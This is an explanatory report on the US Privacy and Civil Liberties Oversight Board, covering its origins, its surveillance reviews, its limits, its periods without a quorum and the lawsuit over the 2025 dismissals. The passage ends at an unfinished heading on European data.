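# How effective is the US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, and how might it be reformed?

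## What is the board, and what was it created to do?

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board (PCLOB, or "the board") is a small independent agency in the US executive branch. Its five members review federal counterterrorism programs, above all surveillance programs, for their effect on privacy and civil liberties. They advise the president and the agencies and report to Congress and the public, but they cannot order an agency to stop or change a program. The board has lacked a quorum since January 2025, when President Trump dismissed its three Democratic members. It needs three members to issue reports, open new projects or seek a subpoena.

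### From the White House to an independent agency

The idea for the board came from the 9/11 Commission, which Congress and President George W. Bush set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In its final report, published on July 22, 2004, the commission accepted that the government would hold more power than before and argued that this called for "an enhanced system of checks and balances", including a board inside the executive branch to watch over civil liberties. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia traces the board's history from that recommendation in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) on the recent dismissals.

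Bush first created a different body, the President's Board on Safeguarding Americans' Civil Liberties, by executive order in August 2004. The order, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, gave seats to twenty serving officials. The deputy attorney general was to chair the board, and its members were to include the general counsels of the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA), who would have been checking their own agencies.

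The Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of December 2004 created the present board, with five members from outside the federal government. But Congress placed the board in the Executive Office of the President and "under the general supervision of the President". The Senate confirmed only the chairman and vice chairman, and all five members served at the president's pleasure. The director of national intelligence could withhold information from the board on national security grounds. The first members did not take their seats until March 2006.

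This arrangement broke down over the board's first annual report to Congress. White House staff edited the text without the members' prior knowledge. The Washington Post counted more than 200 revisions, including the removal of a passage on antiterrorism programs that intelligence officials considered "potentially problematic" for civil liberties. Lanny Davis, a Democratic member who had been a lawyer in the Clinton White House, resigned in May 2007. He told a House subcommittee that July that "it simply was not possible to have independent oversight" while the White House treated members as part of its staff.

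The effort to make the board independent began before Davis resigned. The House passed a bill to do so in January 2007, four months before the resignation, and the Senate passed its own version of the wider bill in March. The resignation gave Congress a vivid example of a problem that the House, at least, had already decided to fix.

The final law, the Implementing Recommendations of the 9/11 Commission Act of August 3, 2007, took the board out of the White House and made all five seats subject to Senate confirmation. Congress gave members six-year terms and deleted the lines about serving at the president's pleasure and about presidential supervision. The law also required the board to report to Congress at least twice a year and to include the views of any dissenting members.

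The 2007 law left the board weaker than it could have been, because Congress did not let the board issue its own subpoenas and did not include an explicit removal protection, a rule that the president may dismiss a member only for a stated cause. Two of the dismissed members have sued, and the issue in their case is whether the board's new structure implies such a rule. The case was still before the appeals court when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the judges to side with the two members. In a brief in the same case, eleven members of Congress (2025) argued that dismissal at will would bring back the "intrusive White House influence" that the 2007 law was meant to end.

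### The mandate as Congress wrote it

Section 2000ee of Title 42 gives the board two main functions, which Congress labeled "advice and counsel" and "oversight".

The board advises on policies that officials are still drafting or have recently put into effect. It reviews proposed laws, regulations and policies, and tells the president and the agencies whether they have given privacy and civil liberties proper weight. When officials want to keep or expand a power, the board must consider whether the agency has balanced its need for the power against privacy and civil liberties, and whether there are adequate supervision and guidelines to limit its use.

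Oversight concerns what the government already does. The board must "continually review" agencies' counterterrorism rules, how agencies carry out those rules, how they share information with one another, and any other actions they take against terrorism. Under the U.S. Code, the board must assess whether actions in that last category appropriately protect privacy and civil liberties and whether they are consistent with the law. The board can therefore fault a lawful program for protecting privacy or civil liberties poorly, which a court usually has little room to do.

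Both functions are limited to counterterrorism. The words "protect the Nation from terrorism", or a close variant, appear in each half of the board's statement of purpose and in every item on the oversight list. Only the passage on enlarging a governmental power omits them, but that passage describes how to give advice and adds no new subject to advise on. The board's jurisdiction therefore depends on a program's purpose, not on how intrusive it is. The board may review an agency's search of travelers' data to find terrorists, but on a plain reading it may not review the same search run by another agency solely to catch tax evaders. The limit is less clear in practice because many intelligence programs serve several purposes, and the board has reviewed large programs in which counterterrorism is only one of the uses.

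The board has a broad right to information within that field. Members and staff may see all relevant agency records, including classified ones, and may interview federal employees. If an agency unreasonably refuses, the board reports the refusal to the head of the agency, who must then provide access. The one express exception, added in 2015, is for covert action, meaning secret operations abroad that a president approves individually.

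The board can publish the information, as far as secrecy allows, and tell Congress. Its reports to Congress must list every proposal that the government went ahead with against the board's advice. Congress evidently expected agencies to ignore the board sometimes, and chose publicity as the remedy.

### The surveillance authorities the board reviews

Most of the board's best-known work concerns three sources of surveillance power and one court.

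The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, or FISA court, is named after the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Its federal judges meet in secret to rule on government requests for certain kinds of intelligence surveillance, usually after hearing only from the government.

Congress added Section 702 to that act in 2008. It lets the government compel American communications companies to help collect the messages of foreigners located abroad. The FISA court approves the program's general rules each year but does not issue a warrant for each target. The program also collects what Americans write or say to those foreigners, and officials can later search the stored data for a particular American, which is called a US person query. Most of the political argument over Section 702 is about those searches. Congress has to renew the law every few years, and last did so for two years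 in the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act of April 2024 (RISAA). *Pulte appointment threatens fragile spy powers deal* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that lawmakers were still negotiating an extension in June 2026.

The text of Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed weeks after the September 11 attacks, allowed the government to obtain business records relevant to an investigation. The NSA, with the FISA court's approval, used it to collect the records of most Americans' telephone calls. These records showed who called whom, when and for how long, but not what they said. The public learned of the collection in 2013 from documents that Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave to journalists. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

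Executive Order 12333, which President Reagan issued in December 1981, governs intelligence collection that falls outside the surveillance statutes, much of it overseas. Congress does not have to renew the order, a president can rewrite it alone, and agencies generally do not need a judge's approval to collect intelligence under it. Congress and the public therefore have fewer chances to learn what agencies do under the order, which makes a reviewer inside the government with security clearances more important.

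### Members and terms

The president nominates all five members and the Senate confirms them. The president must by law choose them for their expertise, without regard to party, but no more than three can belong to the same party. The president must consult the other party's leaders in Congress before choosing someone from outside the president's party.

Only the chairman works full time. The government pays the other four members by the day, and they generally keep their ordinary jobs. Of the members dismissed in 2025, Edward Felten was a Princeton computer science professor throughout his time on the board, and Travis LeBlanc was a partner in a law firm.

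Members serve six-year terms and may be reappointed. Until December 2022, terms were tied to seats, so a new member served only the time left in the seat's current term. For example, the Senate confirmed Felten in October 2018 to a term that ended in January 2019, and had to confirm him again in June 2019. Congress has since changed the rule so that the six years run from the date of appointment.

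The same amendment simplified the holdover, the period in which a member may stay on after a term expires. Its length used to depend on whether the president had nominated a successor and on when the Senate's session ended. Now a member may stay for up to one year, or until a successor arrives if that is sooner. Beth Williams, a Republican and the only member Trump did not dismiss, reached the end of her term on January 29, 2026, so her holdover year ends in late January 2027. Unless the Senate confirms somebody before then, the board will have no members.

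### How often the board has lacked a quorum

The current gap is the longest since the board's early years. It is also the fourth, based on the dates of service listed on PCLOB's *Board Members* web page.

| Period without a quorum | Length | Members in office | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2008 to August 2012 | 54 months | None | Senate confirmed four members |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | 21 months | Two, then one | Senate confirmed three members |
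| July 2021 to February 2022 | 7 months | Two | Two new members took office |
| January 2025 onward | 22 months by December 2026 | One | Not yet ended |

The first gap followed directly from the 2007 law, though two presidents and the Senate all had a share in it. Congress ended the old members' terms 180 days after the signing, at the end of January 2008, and nobody was ready to replace them. (Some accounts start the gap in 2007, but the old members kept their seats until that date.) Bush sent the Senate four nominations during 2008, and the Judiciary Committee acted on none. President Obama made no nominations until December 2010, and then named two people for five seats. *PCLOB Dormant*, published in late 2011 by the Federation of American Scientists, which follows government secrecy, pointed out that these two would not have made a quorum even if the Senate had confirmed them. It concluded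 that "for all practical purposes, there is no Board."

The board had a quorum in August 2012 but was not yet a working agency, because only the chairman could hire staff and the Senate did not confirm David Medine to that post until May 2013. The vote was 53 to 45 and came almost a year and a half after his nomination, according to FAS's *Senate Confirms Chair of Privacy & Civil Liberties Oversight Board*. Senator Charles Grassley, who led the Republican opposition, complained that Medine would not give a plain yes or no when asked whether the country was engaged in a war on terrorism. Congress fixed the staffing problem in 2018 by letting the remaining members hire by unanimous vote when there is no chairman.

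The second gap opened when James Dempsey and Patricia Wald left in January 2017, six months after Medine. Emails described in The Intercept's *The Government's Privacy Watchdog Is Basically Dead, Emails Reveal* (2017) show that members hurried to finish several classified reports before they lost the power to approve them. By March only one member remained, and the board regained its quorum only when the Senate confirmed Felten and two others in October 2018. The third gap, which was shorter, opened when members left in the first half of 2021 before the Senate had confirmed replacements.

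Together the three earlier gaps come to 82 months. Between the changeover in January 2008 and the dismissals in January 2025, 204 months passed, so the board lacked a quorum for about 40 percent of its life as an independent agency before Trump dismissed anyone. Counting the present gap up to December 2026 raises the figure to about 46 percent. (That ignores some six weeks in mid-2025 when, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* recounts, a court order put two members back in office until the appeals court suspended it.)

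Even these figures make the board look somewhat better than it was. Based on the same dates of service, it had a chairman for only about half of those 204 months and all five members for about a third.

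## Has the board changed surveillance law and practice?

The board cannot order changes, so it can affect surveillance law and practice only by influencing a president, an agency head, a judge or enough members of Congress. These officials nearly always have their own reasons to act, so the board's influence is hard to isolate. The best evidence comes from its work on Section 215, Section 702 and Executive Order 12333, where the board or its staff made specific recommendations and officials responded on the record.

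### The telephone records program

The members who took office in August 2012 first picked Section 702 as a priority. They took up the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records only after Snowden's disclosures in June 2013, when a group of senators and then President Obama asked them to. They read classified FISA court opinions and inspector general reports, and watched the NSA demonstrate the database.

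An analyst searching that database began with a number that NSA officials reasonably suspected of a link to terrorism. The analyst could pull the records of every number in contact with it (the first "hop"), then of every number in contact with those, and then repeat the step for a third hop.

PCLOB (2014) concluded, by three votes to two, that Section 215 did not authorize the NSA's bulk collection of telephone records. The statute covers only records relevant to an investigation, but the records had no connection to any particular FBI investigation when the NSA collected them. The majority argued that nearly every call record in the country could be "relevant" only if the word had no limits. It also thought the statute gave no basis for making companies hand over new records every day as customers made calls. And the statute gave the power to the FBI, not the NSA. The majority added that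 the program violated the Electronic Communications Privacy Act, which bars telephone companies from giving customer records to the government, with listed exceptions. All five members agreed that the program was constitutional under existing Supreme Court precedent.

The majority also found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the program had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation. In seven years, the program had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

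The majority therefore recommended that the government end the program and purge the database. Until then, it wanted the NSA to keep records for three years instead of five, limit searches to two hops, and let the FISA court review its grounds for suspicion after each search.

Rachel Brand and Elisebeth Collins Cook, the two Republicans, supported those interim limits but not the shutdown. Brand wrote that the legal question "will be resolved by the courts, not by this Board", and that calling the program unlawful was unfair to the people who ran it. The majority judged the program by what it had achieved so far, but Brand thought the value of this preventive program might become clear only during the next large plot, when analysts could quickly scan old records from several companies. Cook thought the majority undervalued how the program helped investigators rule out false leads. But she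 agreed that the government had not yet shown that the program, as designed, justified its risks to privacy.

Board members gave the White House a near-final draft of the report on January 3, 2014, and met Obama on January 8. On January 17, six days before the report was published, Obama announced that the NSA would need court approval for each search, would stop at two hops, and would eventually give up holding the records itself. The first two measures resemble the board's interim limits, though the court approval went further than the board had asked. But a review group of outside experts appointed by Obama had already reported in December 2013. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later pointed out that this group too had found no evidence that the program was necessary to stop terrorism. The public record does not show whether either body influenced Obama's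 decision.

A year later, the administration had not carried out the larger recommendation. In January 2015 the board reviewed progress on 22 recommendations, 12 from its Section 215 report and 10 from its July 2014 report on Section 702. According to The Intercept's *A Year After Reform Push, NSA Still Collects Bulk Domestic Data*, the board found that the administration had accepted many of them in principle, but that the bulk collection continued. The administration was waiting for Congress to create an alternative, but the board replied that the president could end the program at any time without Congress.

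Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of phone records in June 2015 with the USA FREEDOM Act. Senators used the board's work throughout the debate, according to a 2025 brief by members of Congress. Ron Wyden and Steve Daines cited the board's finding that the program had limited intelligence value, Rand Paul used its description of the program, and Patrick Leahy relied on its legal analysis. The act also created a panel of outside lawyers and experts whom FISA court judges can call on in difficult cases. This was a weaker version of the "Special Advocates" that the board had unanimously recommended.

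Other pressures were at least as strong. Without Snowden there would have been no public debate, and probably no report. Section 215 was also due to expire on June 1, 2015, so the NSA would have lost the provision it relied on if Congress had done nothing. In May 2015 a federal appeals court in New York ruled, in *ACLU v. Clapper*, that Section 215 did not authorize the program. Brand had been right that the question would go to the courts, but the court reached the same conclusion as the board's majority.

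That ruling matters because the board majority's legal view had looked isolated a year earlier. At a February 2014 hearing, published as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), Senator Grassley listed those who disagreed with it: Obama, the previous administration, fifteen FISA court judges, two of the three other district judges who had considered the program, and two of the board's own members. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had opened it by saying that no other public analysis addressed all the crucial questions in the board's report. The FISA court had approved the program in 2006 but did not explain its reasoning in a written opinion until August 2013.

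The board's distinctive contribution was therefore a full legal argument and a check of the government's claims by people who had seen the classified evidence. This probably made ending the program easier to defend, but the board did not start the movement to end it. Congress also did not follow the board's advice exactly. The majority had called for ending the program without requiring a replacement, but the act created one, in which telephone companies kept the records and the government requested those linked to particular numbers. Brand had doubted that leaving the data with the companies would work.

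### Section 702

The board's first report on Section 702, in July 2014, was unanimous and much less critical. In its ten recommendations, the board left the program in place and mostly asked the agencies to explain more to the FISA court and the public. EFF called the report "legally flawed and factually incomplete" and thought the program was too flawed for any of the recommendations to fix.

By January 2015 the government was carrying out most of the ten recommendations or had agreed to. It had not acted on a recommendation to develop a method for measuring whether counterterrorism programs work. The contrast with Section 215 suggests that the adoption rate is a poor measure of the board's effectiveness, since agencies readily accept advice that requires little change.

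Two members, David Medine and Patricia Wald, went further and proposed that the FBI should need a judge's approval to use Section 702 data in criminal matters unrelated to foreign intelligence. Nine years later, a version of that proposal was central to the board's second report.

IAPP's *PCLOB report further divides FISA Section 702 reauthorization talks* (2023), from a professional association for privacy specialists, describes a 3–2 party-line vote on the board's new report on Section 702. The three Democrats accepted that Section 702 was highly valuable but found that US person queries and searches of hundreds or thousands of terms at once posed the most serious risks to privacy. The Brennan Center's *Civil Liberties Advocates' Statement on PCLOB Section 702 Report* (2023) welcomes the report and highlights its disclosure that improper queries related to civil unrest had "numbered in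 the tens of thousands" in little more than a year.

The majority made 19 recommendations, and the two Republicans made seven of their own in a separate statement. Congress passed RISAA seven months later. The members of Congress argue in their brief that "almost half" of the board members' recommendations ended up in the law, but their table matches only ten of the 26 (38 percent) to its sections, six from the majority and four from the Republicans. They mark one of the ten as adopted in part, and for two others they claim only that Congress enacted several of the suggested changes. Without those three, the figure is 27 percent.

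The ten also differ in what they do to government power:

| Effect | Recommendation matched to RISAA | Made by |
|---|---|---|
| Limits collection | Bar the NSA from resuming "abouts" collection, except in emergencies | Majority |
| Limits searches | Restrict FBI queries (several limits, some partial) | Separate statement |
| Adds disclosure | Declassify significant FISA court opinions within 180 days | Majority |
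| Adds disclosure | Publish counts of certain FBI queries (in part) | Majority |
| Adds auditing | Strengthen the FBI's internal audits | Majority |
| Adds auditing | Have the Justice Department review every FBI field office annually | Majority |
| Adds auditing | Explore automated auditing at the FBI | Majority |
| Adds auditing | Improve FBI compliance and audits (several changes) | Separate statement |
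| Creates a crime | Punish leaks of Section 702 information about Americans | Separate statement |
| Extends surveillance | Allow queries to vet visa applicants | Separate statement |

("Abouts" collection means gathering messages that mention a target but are neither to nor from that target. The NSA had already stopped doing it.)

Eight of the ten restrain or supervise surveillance, but only two of those directly limit what agencies may collect or search. Four concern auditing, and they overlap, because the table matches one subsection of RISAA to three recommendations. The new crime is harder to classify because it protects Americans whose information might leak by expanding the government's power to prosecute. Visa vetting extends surveillance, because it lets officials search the data for foreigners whom nobody suspects of anything.

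Changes in law or practice matched 57 percent of the dissenters' recommendations, compared with 32 percent of the majority's. The gap is less surprising because the dissenters asked for less that the intelligence agencies opposed and for some things that the agencies could use. Still, it suggests that the separate statements do more than record disagreement.

The table may also omit a relevant change. In April 2023, Sharon Bradford Franklin, then the board's chair, asked Congress to reform the role of the FISA court's outside advisers. RISAA made their participation mandatory in the court's annual review of Section 702. This change appears in PCLOB's 2026 staff report but is not among the ten in the table.

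The majority's most important recommendation failed. It would have required agencies, with limited exceptions, to get the FISA court's approval before reading the results of a US person query. Biden administration officials opposed it from the start. A National Security Council spokesperson, quoted by Tucker in the Associated Press, called it "operationally unworkable" and warned that it would delay responses to urgent threats. CyberScoop reported that Franklin favored going further and requiring a warrant based on probable cause, but the board as a whole did not.

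In April 2024 a House amendment to require a warrant failed on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress instead kept approval inside the FBI. Under RISAA an FBI attorney must approve US person queries in advance and staff must give written reasons, according to *How the Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act (RISAA) Strengthens Privacy* (2026), a summary by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). These rules restrain the FBI, but they don't require review by a judge.

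As with Section 215, others were pushing in the same direction. *US Spying Law Threatens Privacy* (2023), republished by the Ohio Chamber of Commerce, pointed out that some of the majority's recommendations would have written into law controls that the FBI had already adopted. The President's Intelligence Advisory Board (2023), a separate panel that advises the White House, had also urged limits on the FBI in a review finished in July. The FISA court had complained in 2022 of "persistent and widespread" violations. Any of these could have led Congress to demand more audits.

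RISAA also contained many provisions that did not come from the ten recommendations. House Intelligence Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Himes One-Page Fact Sheet on FISA Section 702* credits the law with more than 50 reforms. Congress also expanded surveillance in ways that match nothing in the table, by widening the range of businesses that the government can compel to help and adding international drug trafficking to the subjects on which agencies may collect intelligence.

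It is harder to establish whether the new restraints have changed practice. ODNI reports that the agencies have carried them all out, and the board's staff concluded in a 2026 report that the restraints were helping to protect privacy. But the board had only one member at the time, and civil liberties groups questioned the report's validity, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The restraints also depend on the law they amended, which expired on June 12, 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026), published ten days later, explains that surveillance could continue for the time being under existing court authorizations.

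### Executive Order 12333

The board's clearest effect on an agency involved no new law. In July 2014 it announced a review of counterterrorism work under Executive Order 12333, and in 2015 it decided to produce a general public report and three detailed studies, which it called "deep dives". Two of the studies examined CIA activities, one of which was the use of financial data against the Islamic State. The third examined the NSA's use of XKEYSCORE, a tool for searching intercepted internet traffic. PCLOB's *Oversight Reports* page shows that the board issued the XKEYSCORE report in December 2020, more than six years after announcing the review. The board had no quorum for 21 of those months.

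The detailed studies were classified, but they reached the Senate Intelligence Committee. In April 2021, Senators Wyden and Martin Heinrich wrote to the heads of the CIA and national intelligence that the CIA had been running a bulk collection program outside the legal framework that Congress and the public believed applied. They said the agency had withheld the nature and full extent of the collection even from their committee until the board's report arrived. They asked for declassification, and in February 2022 the CIA released redacted versions of the financial data study and of the recommendations on its other activity.

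One of those recommendations was that CIA officers write down their reason whenever they searched for information about an American, so that auditors could check the searches. At a public hearing in March 2022, Wyden asked the CIA director, William Burns, to commit to this, and Burns promised to do it within six months. A year later, Burns testified that the CIA had done so.

In this case, the board discovered something the responsible committee did not know. Its finding led fairly directly to an agency rule change, without help from a leak, lawsuit or expiring statute. But the recommendation came from the board's staff, not from a vote of the members, and it became a public commitment only because a senator took it up. The evidence also has weaknesses. Burns's testimony is the CIA's own account of its compliance, and the whole story comes from the 2025 brief, which lists a lawyer from Wyden's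 office as counsel.

The XKEYSCORE review produced no comparable result, and one of the board's members attacked it. Travis LeBlanc voted against the report and in 2021 released an unclassified statement explaining why. He said the majority had largely described the tool instead of investigating it, and had not pressed the NSA hard enough on its legal justification or on what happened to Americans' communications. Brand and Cook had dissented for the opposite reason, that the board had gone too far in second-guessing an agency. Most of the XKEYSCORE material is still secret, so outsiders cannot easily judge whether LeBlanc was right.

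### What citations and matching provisions can show

Quotations of the board in congressional debate show that members find its work useful and expect colleagues to respect it, but not that it changed anyone's vote. Wyden was pressing the NSA about its collection of Americans' data before Snowden's disclosures, and would presumably have voted to end the bulk program even without the board's report. Citations can also work against reform. Because the board's majority in 2023 stopped short of recommending a warrant requirement, opponents of the warrant amendment could point out that even the privacy board had not asked for one.

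A match between a recommendation and a law shows only that the board and Congress wanted the same thing. The evidence of influence would be stronger if the idea had appeared first in the board's work, or if a lawmaker had changed position after reading it. Visa vetting comes closer to that standard than most recommendations, because Beth Williams proposed it to a House subcommittee in April 2023, a year before it became law. But the idea could still have come from an earlier source, such as the agencies that wanted to use it.

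Counting matches can also understate what the board does. The count leaves out the CIA's new rule on written reasons, which required no legislation, and an idea that came within one vote of passing the House. It also leaves out changes that agencies make during a review. In July 2024 the board issued a letter, not a full report, to close its study of how Customs and Border Protection uses airline passenger records. The board says it had worked with the agency on substantive changes that reduced the risk to Americans' privacy.

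## What limits the board's effectiveness?

Critics usually start with the board's legal powers. Its mandate covers only terrorism, it cannot issue subpoenas or examine covert action, many of its reports are secret, and its budget is small. These limits have narrowed or slowed some reviews, but little public evidence shows that any of them stopped a review. Losing its quorum did stop the board from opening new reviews, and a court victory for the dismissed members would no longer restore the quorum by itself.

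### A mandate tied to terrorism

The clearest example of the mandate's effect is the board's work on Executive Order 12333. Agencies rely on the order to collect all kinds of foreign intelligence, but the board announced a review of only their counterterrorism work. Collection for other purposes, such as following a foreign government's economic plans, got no comparable review.

The board's limit to counterterrorism matters less when one program serves several purposes. Terrorism is only one use of Section 702, but the board examined the whole program. Its 2023 report could therefore disclose improper searches related to civil unrest, a subject the board might not have been able to examine separately. It should likewise be able to examine searches about international drug trafficking, which Congress added to Section 702 in 2024. But if an agency built a separate database for drug cases, the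 board would probably have no authority over it.

The best argument for limiting the board's scope is that a board with four part-time members would do worse work if it had to oversee the whole government, and inspectors general and congressional committees already cover the rest. But an inspector general generally covers a single agency, while the board can follow data from the agency that collects it to the agencies that search it.

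### Records and subpoenas

The statute gives the board the right to see an agency's records without a subpoena. Subpoenas are for people and companies outside the government, such as a telephone company or a former contractor, and a majority of the board's members must ask the attorney general to issue one. The attorney general then has 30 days to issue it or explain in writing why not, and must tell the House and Senate Judiciary Committees about any refusal.

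The trouble with this rule is that the attorney general runs the Justice Department, which includes the FBI and defends surveillance programs in court. The head of a department under review therefore decides whether the board can compel a witness. No refusal is publicly known, so the cost of the rule is so far theoretical. (It may have discouraged members from asking, which would leave no trace.)

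The board's right to agency records has worked fairly well, as the Section 215 report and the CIA study showed. Even Travis LeBlanc, when he criticized the XKEYSCORE report, mainly faulted his colleagues for what they failed to ask. But no judge enforces the right, so if an agency head ignores the statute, the board can only complain to the president, Congress or the public.

### Covert action

In 2015, Congress barred the board from access to information about covert action, soon after its chairman, David Medine, had suggested in print that the board could help review drone strikes on Americans suspected of terrorism. The bar ruled out such reviews before any had begun.

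The covert action bar does not affect most of the board's work. The statutory definition of covert action excludes activities whose main purpose is to acquire intelligence, so the board can generally still review surveillance programs. Supporters of the bar can also point out that the president must already report covert actions to the congressional intelligence committees. This addresses the concern about secrecy from Congress, but those committees have many other duties and rarely explain to the public how they weighed civil liberties.

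### Secret reports

The board must publish its reports "to the greatest extent" that secrecy rules allow. But it cannot declassify another agency's information, so the agency under review has a large say in what the public learns, as the CIA and the NSA did with the Executive Order 12333 studies.

Secrecy has weakened these reviews more clearly than the subpoena rule has. The board influences agencies mainly through publicity, and a classified report can put pressure on an agency only if the few people cleared to read it act. In the CIA's case, Senator Ron Wyden did, and the agency changed its rules. But the board has also persuaded agencies to release a good deal of information, and its 2014 and 2023 reports described Section 702 in detail that the government had not previously made public.

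### Money and time

Congress gave the board about $14 million for fiscal year 2024, which paid for a few dozen staff at most. That year it gave more than 5,000 times as much, $76.5 billion, to the National Intelligence Program, the larger of the two federal intelligence budgets. The comparison exaggerates the mismatch, since much of that money pays for things like satellites that raise few questions about Americans' privacy. Still, the board has to choose a handful of programs to review.

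Its reviews are also slow, and vacancies explain only part of the delay. The board had a quorum for most of the time it took to produce the XKEYSCORE report. The small staff, the part-time members and the agencies' pace could all have contributed, but the public record does not show how much each did.

Critics of part-time service tend to overlook that it lets the board recruit people like Edward Felten, who would probably not have given up a professorship to serve. It also means that members do not depend on a government salary. When the district court asked about back pay, LeBlanc and Felten said the government would owe them none because of their outside earnings, according to the docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

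### Working without a quorum

Without a quorum, the board cannot adopt reports, open projects or request subpoenas. It also cannot close existing projects, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. Staff can continue work that the members had already approved.

Staff reports are a poor substitute for the board's own. Without a quorum, staff can examine a new agency program only if it falls within a project the board had already approved. The one remaining member can also block a staff report, which no single member of a full board can do. That member now serves under a president who has just dismissed three colleagues. Staff reports also carry no votes or separate statements, so Congress cannot see where members with the same access to classified information disagree.

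Beth Williams, the remaining member, has maintained that the agency's work continues, and its output partly supports her. The staff published a report on facial recognition at airport checkpoints in May 2025 and one on Section 702 in 2026. But the board had taken up both subjects while it had a quorum, and fewer such projects will remain the longer it goes without one.

Trump could restore the quorum without appointing any Democrats. The law allows three members from one party, so two more Republicans would be enough while Williams remains on the board. When her holdover year ends in late January 2027, a quorum will require three new members. The Senate has not confirmed anyone since the dismissals.

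### The dismissals and the lawsuit

On January 21, 2025, the deputy director of presidential personnel emailed LeBlanc and Felten, telling them to resign within two days or lose their posts. Trump had nominated both in his first term. They refused, and the White House dismissed them along with the chair, Sharon Bradford Franklin, whose term was about to end. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) pointed out that the administration gave no basis for the dismissals.

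LeBlanc and Felten, but not Franklin, sued in February. They argued that the only purpose of removing them was "to deny the Board a quorum" and so keep information from Congress and the public.

Judge Reggie Walton ruled for the two dismissed Democratic members on May 21, 2025. Bloomberg Law's *US Privacy Board Democratic Members' Dismissal Overturned* (2025) reported that he held that Congress had meant to restrict removal and that the Constitution allowed it to. His injunction ordered officials other than Trump to treat the two as members. The federal appeals court in Washington suspended the ruling on July 1.

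Later that month, the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. According to Bloomberg Law's *Appeal of Trump's Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir* (2025), the judges had scheduled argument on the appeal itself for October 28. On October 1 they took the case off the calendar to wait for the Supreme Court's decision in *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Supreme Court ruled in June 2026. The appeal was apparently still undecided on November 13, when James urged the judges to protect the board's independence.

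### Does the statute protect the members?

The statute does not expressly restrict removal. Nextgov's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) explains that Walton relied on the board's design as a nonpartisan body of experts, which he thought was incompatible with dismissal at will. The members' best historical evidence is that in 2007 Congress deleted the line about serving at the president's pleasure. It is hard to see what the deletion achieved if the president could still dismiss members at any time.

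The Justice Department replied that the statute's text does not clearly protect members from removal. It called it "particularly implausible" that Congress had created such a protection in 2007 while rewriting so much of the statute, according to MLex's *US DOJ tells appeals court Congress did not grant PCLOB members removal protections* (2025). Twenty states and the Arizona legislature supported the government. *Brief of Peter Swire as Amicus Curiae Supporting Plaintiffs-Appellees* (2025) backed LeBlanc and Felten, as did the eleven members of Congress.

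The three appeals judges who suspended Walton's ruling thought the government would probably win on this point. Their order, one of the case documents collected by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, applied a rule the Supreme Court had repeated days earlier, that Congress must use "very clear and explicit language" to limit removal. The judges accepted that courts have occasionally inferred a limit from a statute's structure, but only for bodies that decide cases, like the commission that ruled on war claims after the Second World War. The board analyzes what agencies do and gives advice, but does not decide cases.

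LeBlanc and Felten had also warned that a suspension would leave the board without a quorum. The judges answered that the Supreme Court had heard similar arguments about two other agencies but had still kept the dismissed officials out while their cases continued.

Courts now require explicit language to limit removal, and under that rule the members have the weaker case. But Congress could reasonably have thought in 2007 that fixed terms and the word "independent" were enough. The statute for the Securities and Exchange Commission is also silent on removal, yet as late as 2010 the Supreme Court decided a case on the shared understanding that a president could dismiss its commissioners only for cause.

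### Would the Constitution allow protection?

If the statute protects the members, a court must still decide whether Congress had the power to do so. For ninety years the main precedent was *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that let Congress limit the president's power to remove members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Later cases narrowed it to expert agencies with several members and no "substantial" executive power. The board seemed to fit that description well.

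In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court overruled that precedent by six votes to three. It held that the FTC exercises executive power because it makes binding rules, decides cases against businesses and sues in federal court, so its commissioners must be removable at will. The majority left open the possibility of removal protection only for an agency that "exercises no part of the executive power".

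The board's defenders must now show that it has no executive power at all, whereas before this they could argue that it had very little. They can point out that the board makes no rules for private parties, imposes no penalties and files no lawsuits. The majority also cited an older decision that treated powers "of an investigative and informative nature" as possible aids to Congress, and much of the board's work fits that description. Even the board's inability to issue subpoenas helps, because a weaker board is easier to defend as exercising none of the president's power.

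The government also has a strong argument. Congress placed the board in the executive branch and told it to advise the president, and the appeals judges have already described its members as principal officers who report only to the president. The *Slaughter* majority said Congress may create independent agencies to assist with its own functions but "may not foist those agencies upon the President". The opinion does not settle how to treat an agency that, like the board, serves both branches. On the same day, the Supreme Court upheld protections for the governors of the Federal Reserve because of that institution's distinct history, but a board created in 2004 could hardly rely on the same reasoning.

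*Slaughter* did not change the question of whether the board's statute protects members from removal. LeBlanc could still lose even if he persuaded the judges that the board has no executive power, because Congress never wrote that protection into the statute.

A court victory for LeBlanc and Felten would also achieve less now than it would have in 2025. Walton's order recognized LeBlanc's term as running to January 2028, but Felten could stay only until January 29, 2026. Reinstating LeBlanc now would give the board two members, one short of a quorum, and he would be its only member once Williams left.

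The case also shows that a president who wants less scrutiny benefits when the board lacks a quorum, because the board's job is to watch the executive branch. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests that quorum requirements could limit a president's control of an agency, because the Senate could stop the agency from acting by refusing to confirm nominees. That reasoning fits agencies that regulate the public better than it fits the board.

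### The agreement on European data

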